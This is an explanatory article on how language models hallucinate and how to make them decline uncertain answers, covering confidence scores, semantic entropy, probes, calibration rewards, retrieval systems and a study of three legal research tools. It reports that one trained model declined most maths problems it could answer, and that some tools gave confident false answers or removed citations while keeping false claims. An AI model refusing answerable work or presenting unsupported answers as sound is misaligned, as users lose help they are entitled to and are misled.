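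Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components, active by default, leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other components suppress this group and the model answers. The suppressing components stay inactive for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model answered that he plays chess.

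The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The components for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these components strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

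These experiments show that the components can cause a model to answer or decline, but the experiments cover only part of the process. Anthropic's researchers studied a few prompts in detail, and often had to push the components far beyond their normal range to see an effect. Activating the components for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested how far recognising a name differs from knowing the facts, using four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Measures of internal activity separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00), even in the smallest model. But the smallest model did not get all five answers fully correct for any of the 42 famous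 athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. A more lenient grading, which ignored harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised these counts to 6 and 33.

The models also almost never used the signal when answering. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented ones, they declined twice and hedged once. The models contained the information needed to decline many of these questions, but their training had not connected it to declining. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often declined when the name was little known, while others always produced a confident biography.

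Fame does not reliably predict where errors occur. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions about scientists with a right and a wrong candidate. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. One Claude setting chose wrongly in 17.4% of those cases and in 34.2% of the others. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution. The Karpathy error fits this explanation, because the model named a well-known paper from his field.

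A system that recognises a name still needs a way to check the particular answer. Brzezinka's measures of internal activity were much worse at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes than at separating famous names from invented ones. A classifier trained on the internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the largest model but did not work consistently across models. Sampling five answers and measuring how closely they agreed in meaning gave an AUROC of up to 0.87 but took five times as much computation.

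## How can a language model be made to decline when it is likely to be wrong?

Developers have two main ways to make a language model decline. They can leave the model unchanged, compute a confidence score for each answer, and withhold every answer that scores below a threshold. Or they can train the model to output "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong. Some methods combine these approaches by training the model to output an accurate confidence score and then applying a threshold to that score.

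### Scoring an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. The simplest confidence score is the product of these probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers get lower products, so many systems use an average per token instead, which in this example is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Neither score requires running the model again. But both measure the probability of the exact wording, which can be low even when the model strongly favors one fact, because the probability is split among many ways of phrasing it.

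Token probabilities are also too high in models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it down. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model on questions that require combining several facts, and the probability of the final answer differed from actual accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Despite this error, the probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any other score the paper tested (AUROC 0.72), so it could still be used to set a threshold below which the model declines to answer.

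A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. How well this works depends on the model and the subject. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested leading models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-5's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.84), while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was barely better than chance (0.56). On 100 very hard maths problems, both scored about 0.70.

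Another option is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true, a method that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) called P(True). The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model makes up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. A system can therefore ask the same question several times and check how far the answers agree. The difficulty is that one answer can take many forms. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring agreement. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Vienna" and "It was Vienna, Austria" do, but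 "Vienna" and "Austria" do not, because being in Austria does not imply being in Vienna. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which city a composer was born.

| Meaning | Answers | Share $p_c$ | $-p_c\ln p_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Salzburg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Prague | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
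| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same city and 2.30 if they named ten different ones. A system that declines whenever the entropy is above 0.5 would decline this question, but it would answer one on which nine of the ten samples agreed (entropy 0.33). Answers need to be grouped by meaning because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If all ten answers meant Vienna but came in five wordings, each used twice, a system that compared only the words would calculate an entropy of 1.61 and treat the model as less certain than in the table's example, where its answers disagreed.

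Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. The score also applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so in the example it is 0.90 whether the system's final answer is Vienna or Prague. Calculating it takes a lot of extra computation, because the model has to produce ten more answers and something has to compare them.

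Sampling several answers can be worth the extra computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested several scores on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. At the same coverage, 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld using token probability. Semantic entropy is not better on every task. When Yang and colleagues used scores to predict which maths problems a small model could solve, the lowest token probability in one answer did about as well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect) as semantic entropy from five answers (0.75).

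### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use logistic regression on the activity at the last token of the response. They need thousands of answers marked right or wrong to train the probe, but after that it adds very little computation.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, tested probes on six models. To keep a well-calibrated but useless confidence score from ranking highest, their measure averages the value of the resulting decisions over all thresholds. A confidence score that leads to the right decision every time gets 1, and one that gives every answer 50% gets 0.75 if half the answers are right. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model's own probability got 0.72 and the best probe 0.83. On choosing and filling in calls to software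 tools, the figures were 0.53 and 0.88. On summaries of scientific papers, the best probes got 0.78, but recalibrating the model's own probability gave 0.77, so using the model's internal activity added almost nothing.

### When a model checks its own answer

Asking a model to check its own answer takes a second pass, which is worth the extra computation only if it identifies wrong answers better than the probabilities from the first pass. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, May 2026) compares the two methods using five small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives error rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two probability scores come from the tokens of each option, one as an average per token and the other as a total.

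| Confidence score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% | TruthfulQA, 80% | TruthfulQA, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Total token probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

On ARC, self-verification did much better than the average token probability, but the average was an easy score to beat. The average had an AUROC of 0.56, so declining when it was low hardly reduced the error rate. The total probability, which needs no second pass, gave a lower error rate than self-verification at 80% coverage but a higher one at 50%. Part of the difference may come from accuracy, since the two probability scores can select different options and self-verification judged only the option chosen by the average.

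On TruthfulQA, self-verification gave a small gain and the total probability a larger one at both levels of coverage. Self-verification made results worse for some other models. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. For the smallest Qwen model, rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62. Phalod suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that self-verification may catch a slip in reasoning but not a falsehood that is plausible to the model. A model that has learned a misconception would presumably confirm it when asked.

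### How training damages confidence, and how it can repair it

In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was clearly worse afterwards, but GPT-4's probabilities could still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

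Other kinds of post-training have also worsened calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares versions of two open models. The versions trained only on pairs of better and worse responses had the worst calibration. Rescaling their probabilities improved it, as did further training aimed at calibration.

Reinforcement learning can also make models overconfident. The model attempts each question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0, a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 40 to 46 points, and the AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

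Their alternative, RLCR, has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that number from the reward. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one,

$$\text{reward}=y-(q-y)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating $q=p$. That average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties for miscalibration don't always favor the likelier answer. With the logarithmic penalty often used in statistics, a model with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average if it stated a confidence of 50%, but it could earn zero by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

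On the type of question used in training, RLCR reduced the average gap from 37 points to 3 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other datasets, the gap was 21 points, the AUROC was 0.68, and accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary rewards. RLCR more than reversed the damage, but confidence that is off by 21 points on average is still a poor basis for a threshold on unfamiliar questions.

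Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from Chow's rule. They first tried to train a model with 4 billion parameters to follow a confidence target $t$ stated in the question, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. But the model declined about as often whatever the target was, and it declined too much even when $t$ was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty. They attribute this to the noise that random targets add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. At a target of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points, and the average penalty over all targets between 0 and 1 is infinite. A model that has not yet learned to read the target would learn only that wrong answers are heavily penalized.

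The model then stated its confidence $p$, and its score was averaged over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. At each threshold, the system answers if $p\ge t$, earning 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Otherwise it declines and earns $2t-1$. The average is $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward.

With this version, the trained model's AUROC on the 100 hard maths problems was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1%. GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68%) but had a lower AUROC (0.71). Although the trained model had trained only on maths, its AUROC on SimpleQA also rose, from 0.56 to 0.70. It answered only 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its stated confidence was far too high. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe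 its calibration there as comparable to that of much larger models.

A model can also be trained to rate its confidence in each step of a solution, so that a system can flag a doubtful step instead of withholding the whole answer. In one experiment, the training data didn't label individual steps as right or wrong, so the reward treated the lowest step rating as the model's confidence in the final result. This encouraged the model to give low ratings to the steps that contained errors. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

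### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answers. The model first answers every question in a training set. The researchers then add "I am sure" to the correct answer for each question the model got right and "I am unsure" for each one it got wrong, and fine-tune the model on these texts. In a variant, they ask each question ten times and attach "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers vary most.

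On exam questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model's precision, averaged over all thresholds, was 69% with R-Tuning and 52% with ordinary fine-tuning. On simple factual questions of the kind used in training, the two methods scored almost the same. On facts from other fields, a smaller LLaMA model did worse with R-Tuning (75% against 78%).

The labels in R-Tuning describe what the model knew before training, so they can become outdated as training changes the model. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores what the model does at each stage of training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

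The training method compares each attempt with the average of the attempts at the same question. Suppose a model makes five attempts, of which four are wrong and one is "I don't know". If declining earned −1 like a mistake, all five would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. TruthRL scores declining as 0, so the average is −0.8 and declining becomes more likely. If three attempts are right, one is wrong and one declines, the average is 0.4 and declining becomes less likely. The change happens where right and wrong answers are equally common, which is the same 50% threshold as before.

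Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model answered without access to documents, training reduced its wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3% of all questions, and its right answers only from 40.1% to 38.7%. When the reward instead treated declining as a mistake, the model almost stopped declining and answered 57.2% of the questions wrongly.

### One operating point or a whole curve

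If a system gives an answer and a confidence score for every question, its operator can move along the whole risk–coverage curve by changing the score threshold. When a model writes "I don't know" instead, the operator has no answer to release. The operator could add a score and withhold more answers, but could not raise coverage above the level set in training. A model trained to state its confidence, as in RLCR, still answers every question, so the whole curve remains available.

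Retraining a model with a different reward for declining should change its balance between coverage and errors. If declining earns $r$, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, then under Chow's rule the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Setting $r$ to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with these three rewards, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of trivia questions. Coverage varied by less than five points in eight of their nine combinations of model and dataset. Wei and colleagues had found larger changes in coverage (85%, 76% and 66%) for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents. Adjusting the reward can therefore sometimes control coverage, but each setting requires another training run and the result is hard to predict.

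One reason may be that training compares attempts at the same question. Terven and colleagues point out that if the model answers on every attempt, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards equally in their scoring scheme, so the comparison doesn't change. If the model declines on every attempt, the rewards are all equal and don't push the model to start answering. The penalty can influence training only through questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes declines.

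Another possible control is to state the threshold in the question. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted to the stated threshold, but not enough. After Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with stated thresholds, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered its coverage of trivia questions by only about two percentage points.

### The two approaches at the same coverage

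Comparing a model trained to decline with a confidence threshold is fair only if both answer the same share of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 for three training methods: R-Tuning, TruthRL, and UCPO, which adjusts the credit for declining as training proceeds. To match each trained model's coverage, they set a threshold on a confidence score for both the original model and a version they had trained on the same questions with rewards for accuracy alone. The table shows selective risk, averaged over three models and three datasets.

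| Method of training to decline | The trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the original model already beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL beat the original model, so the researchers asked where its advantage came from. A model can end up with fewer errors by answering better or by choosing better what to decline:

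$$\text{errors left}=\text{errors at first}-(\text{errors corrected}-\text{right answers spoiled})-\text{errors withheld}$$

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong, but it declines 30, including 25 of those 40. It then makes 15 errors in 70 answers, a selective risk of 21%. If training also corrects a net 5 of the remaining answers, the model makes 10 errors and the risk falls to 14%, although the model is no better at choosing what to decline.

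TruthRL's advantage was of this kind. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, nearly the same as the 84.6% for those that semantic entropy declined. The rest of the difference came from better answers, which ordinary training for accuracy can also provide. After such training, the probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering and for which the probe's risk was 5 points lower. In the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower.

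Accuracy training often made the confidence scores taken from the model's own probabilities and samples less reliable, especially in Llama. Probes were affected less because the researchers refitted them after training. The results cover only small models and short factual questions, but in those cases there is little reason to train a model to decline if its operator can run a good confidence score.

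Terven and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same month with a different design. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer or decline in four ways, varying how many attempts they compared, how many thresholds they paired with each question, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold. Before this training, the model answered 79% of the trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The most successful variant answered 28% and got 22% of those wrong. None of the variations consistently improved on the others across three repetitions. On the same questions, the separate selector described earlier answered more than the most successful variant, with a smaller share of its answers wrong, and took about a third as long to train as one reinforcement learning run. Each of those runs used only 504 questions, so the experiment does not rule out better results from longer training.

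### Right answers lost

Critics of training models to decline object that the models then decline questions they could have answered. The worst measured case supports this objection. Wei and colleagues trained a model with a version of R-Tuning that replaces the training answer with "I don't know" wherever the model failed in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the resulting model declined 91.3% of the questions. Right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, while wrong ones fell only from 16.3% to 6.4%. Nearly three quarters of the answers it still gave were wrong, so it was not choosing to answer the questions it was good at. It had been trained to decline on factual questions, but it also declined maths problems, where this was seldom needed. The TruthRL model, trained on the same factual questions, declined 2.7% of the maths problems and got 84.6% right.

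The losses were smaller on factual questions. The table gives results per 100 questions, averaged over four datasets and without access to documents. The model declined the remaining questions.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 32 | 53 | 15 |
| R-Tuning | 20 | 34 | 47 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 37 | 63 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 31 | 21 | 49 |
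| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| R-Tuning | 10 | 11 | 79 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 29 | 71 | 1 |
| TruthRL | 19 | 13 | 69 |

Compared with the released models, TruthRL lost 1 right answer with Llama and 4 with Qwen. This understates the loss, because the same amount of training could have gone into accuracy. Compared with models trained that way, TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers with Llama and 10 fewer with Qwen, but it also gave 43 and 58 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, TruthRL scores higher than those models when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.17 points. With Llama, R-Tuning gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than TruthRL. With Qwen, it gave 9 fewer right answers than TruthRL and avoided fewer than 2 additional wrong ones.

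Thresholds also lose right answers. In the comparison by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined, 15% of those withheld by a semantic-entropy threshold, and 41% of those withheld by a token-probability threshold. An operator can at least lower a threshold to recover some of those answers.

Training can also destroy a model's ability to answer, as happened when Yang and colleagues trained models only on "solve" or "delegate" labels. Models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions of success kept all of their maths performance on average and predicted their success better. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters also preserved performance in the two models tested on maths, but their predictions were less accurate.

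Mistakes in automatic grading may add to the losses. When Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found 40 correct answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong. They deliberately sampled some kinds of response more heavily, so the overall rate of such mistakes is unknown. Still, training a model with such a grader penalizes some correct answers, which encourages it to decline questions it can answer.

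## Does answering only from retrieved text lower the error rate?

A language model that answers from memory has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A retrieval-only system instead searches a set of documents and answers only from what it finds, so it should decline any question the documents do not answer. This usually lowers the error rate, but the system loses coverage of those questions, and it can still make errors even when every answer has a real source.

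### Copying, quoting and writing freely

Designs differ in how much of the answer the system may write itself. The table runs from the strictest design to the freest.

| Design | Errors that remain | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Return a stored answer | The answer belongs to a different question or is out of date | All those for which nobody has written an answer |
| Copy a phrase from a passage | The phrase is of the right type but answers something else | Those whose answer does not appear as a phrase |
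| Write an answer and quote a passage in support | The quotation is real but false, or does not support the answer | Those that no short quotation can support |
| Write freely from retrieved documents | All of these, plus statements found in no document | Few, unless the system declines when the documents fall short |

A system that can only return stored replies can't invent facts, but it can still give wrong answers. Suppose a bank's help page has a stored reply saying that transfers abroad cost £5. The system can give this reply to a customer who asked about domestic transfers, and it will keep giving it after the fee goes up, until someone edits the text. It also can't answer questions that the staff haven't written replies for, and the hand-built knowledge bases of the 1980s were limited in the same way.

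A system that copies phrases can use any sentence in its documents, so it covers more questions. Its typical mistake is copying a related but wrong phrase. In the SQuAD 2.0 test, for example, a system asked for the name of a 1937 treaty might copy the name of a 1940 law from the sentence that mentions the treaty. A phrase-copying system also can't say whether a fee has risen if the documents list only the old and new amounts, because the word "yes" doesn't appear in them.

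A system can answer in its own words and quote the retrieved text as evidence. But an exact quotation proves only that the words are in the document. For example, a quotation from a bank's 2019 price list gives the wrong fee if the bank has changed the fee since then.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind language model that had to quote its evidence. The system sent each question to Google Search, and a model with 280 billion parameters read the pages and wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each with a quotation. While the model was quoting, the software let it produce only text that appeared in the page. A second model, trained on people's ratings of earlier answers, scored the candidates. The system gave the highest-scoring answer, or replied "I don't know" if that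 score was below a threshold.

Raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to convince them it was true. The table shows results for factual questions typed into Google and for requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The last two columns are calculated from the others. At 70% coverage, the share of good answers was slightly above the figure shown.

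| Questions | Coverage | Good share of answers | Good per 100 questions | Not good per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 100% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Factual | 70% | 90% | 63 | 7 |
| Explanations | 100% | 67% | 67 | 33 |
| Explanations | 70% | 80% | 56 | 14 |

On the factual questions, declining to answer lost 17 good answers and avoided 13 bad ones, so it was worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer was more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On the explanations, it lost 11 good answers and avoided 19 bad ones, so the harm needed to be only about 0.6 times the benefit. These figures are rough because each set had only about 120 questions.

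Much of GopherCite's quality came from choosing among candidate answers. On the factual questions, the model's first answer was good only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the best-scoring of 64 candidates. Requiring quotations did not by itself prevent bad answers. When asked on which day the pubs ran dry in a poem, the system gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date.

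An answer that raters judged plausible and supported could still be false. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support because few people have written that Red Bull does not give you wings. The system did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains because it found an article refuting that myth.

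On this test, GopherCite, which uses search, gave informative answers more often than the original model without search (96.9% versus 82.2%), but gave true answers less often (22.4% versus 31.0%). GopherCite's developers had trained it to always answer directly, which may explain part of the drop in true answers.

Some true statements have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting that statement would require a list of every president's occupations. A system that must quote one passage has to decline such questions or support its answer badly. The system can also quote a single study accurately without mentioning that others failed to replicate it.

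### When the passages do not contain the answer

Most current systems give a language model the retrieved passages and let it write freely, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when the passages are on topic but lack the answer. They call passages sufficient if a plausible, definite answer can be drawn from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

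*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the web's "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about the usual causes of the error is relevant but insufficient to answer it, while one that names CERN is sufficient. The story about the room at CERN is a legend, so a passage can be sufficient and still be false.

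Because this definition doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, a system can check for sufficiency before it replies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Joren and colleagues then used the model to sort the questions in three datasets by whether the supplied passages were sufficient. In one dataset, where each question requires combining two to four facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of questions.

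All three leading models in the study declined less often when they received passages.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The models declined fewer questions when given passages, but they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages didn't contain enough information. The smaller Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure probably overstates the harm somewhat, since questions with insufficient passages tend to be harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident.

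Declining to answer whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. In some cases, the model could answer without the passages or supply the one fact they lacked. In others, it answered a yes-or-no question correctly by chance, or Gemini had wrongly labeled the passages insufficient.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined a smaller model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the passages were sufficient with the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They used logistic regression, as Watson's engineers had, to turn the two into one score, and applied a threshold to it. Such a system might accept an answer at 60% confidence when the passages are sufficient but require 85% when they are not.

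Combining confidence with the sufficiency judgement raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% at many levels of coverage, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on one dataset when it answered only the questions it was most certain about, and exceeded 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage. On the hardest dataset, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency judgement did not improve its results. Joren and colleagues also trained models on examples answered with "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

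Better search would not remove all the errors either, because models also gave wrong answers when the passages contained enough information to answer. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that longer retrieved text brings in irrelevant material that makes answers worse, and they propose splitting the text up.

Another approach is to keep searching until the evidence is sufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in a project. A single search finds the server's ID number but not its specifications, which are in another database. A system that can search again could look up the number there instead of declining to answer.

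A system can also check each part of a question separately. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split scientific claims into conditions and had a separate model compare each condition with the evidence. Their system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition, and rejects it if the evidence contradicts any of them. Accuracy differed little among the six language models they tested, but the error rate fell substantially when the system declined to judge the claims it was least confident about.

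This system's confidence score depends only on the critical condition with the clearest evidence. For yes-or-no medical questions, one supported condition is enough for a "yes" if the evidence contradicts none of the others. The system could therefore answer "yes" with high confidence even when it has no evidence about half of the question.

### Three legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software have claimed that retrieval prevents hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant answered from reliable sources or not at all. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to one LexisNexis product and two from Thomson Reuters (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They registered the questions with an outside organisation before testing, so they could not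 choose them based on how the tools performed, and graded every response by hand.

A response counted as wrong if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing sources. In the table, the wrong share is 100% minus the other two shares, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three. The score is in points per 100 questions, with 1 point subtracted for each wrong answer.

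| Tool | Accurate | Wrong | Incomplete or declined | Wrong share of complete answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 48 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% | 9 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 18% | 62% | 47% | 2 |

Ask Practical Law AI declined or gave an incomplete response far more often than the other tools, yet almost half of its complete answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave more than twice as many complete answers, and a much smaller share of them were wrong. The two tools gave about the same number of wrong answers per question, so they look about equally reliable by that measure alone.

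Magesh and colleagues attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete responses to the documents it searches. It searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, while the other two tools also search court decisions and statutes. A gap in the documents can make a tool decline to answer, but unlike a good confidence score, it does not identify which of the remaining answers are doubtful.

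Lexis+ AI scores highest of the three tools whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, and it stays above zero up to a penalty of about 3.8 points. Ask Practical Law AI overtakes the Westlaw tool when the penalty exceeds about 1.5 points, but both then score below zero, so a lawyer would do better with neither. This calculation gives no credit for correct answers without citations, which some users would still find helpful.

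All three tools were wrong less often than GPT-4, which answered without documents and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. But according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Ask Practical Law AI's error rate among complete answers was similar to GPT-4's. Its lower error count therefore came mostly from giving fewer complete answers.

The errors show how an answer can go wrong while citing a real document:

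- Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force. It cited the very decision in which the state's supreme court struck the law down.
- It also described a Californian rule on vehicle searches as valid and cited the case that overturned it.
- The Westlaw tool reported that a court had recognized players' rights to things they made in an online game. The cited decision was only describing an announcement by the defendant.
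- When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge.

Checking that the source exists and contains similar words would not reveal the error in the first three cases. A reader has to know which part of a judgment states the court's own decision and whether a later court has overruled it.

A safeguard against citing bad law can also make errors harder to detect. Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool writes the answer first and then removes citations to cases flagged as bad law. If so, the false statement stays in the answer and the reader loses the easiest way to check it.

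Answer length may explain some of the difference between the tools, because one false statement was enough to make a response wrong. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Length does not explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, whose answers were the shortest, at 175 words.

### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that critics objected because the study left out the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that tool three times, but granted it after the first results appeared. A company spokesperson told Law360 that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for researching cases and statutes, and that the Westlaw tool was the right one for that.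 When the researchers tested the Westlaw tool, it gave more correct answers than Ask Practical Law AI but also more wrong ones.

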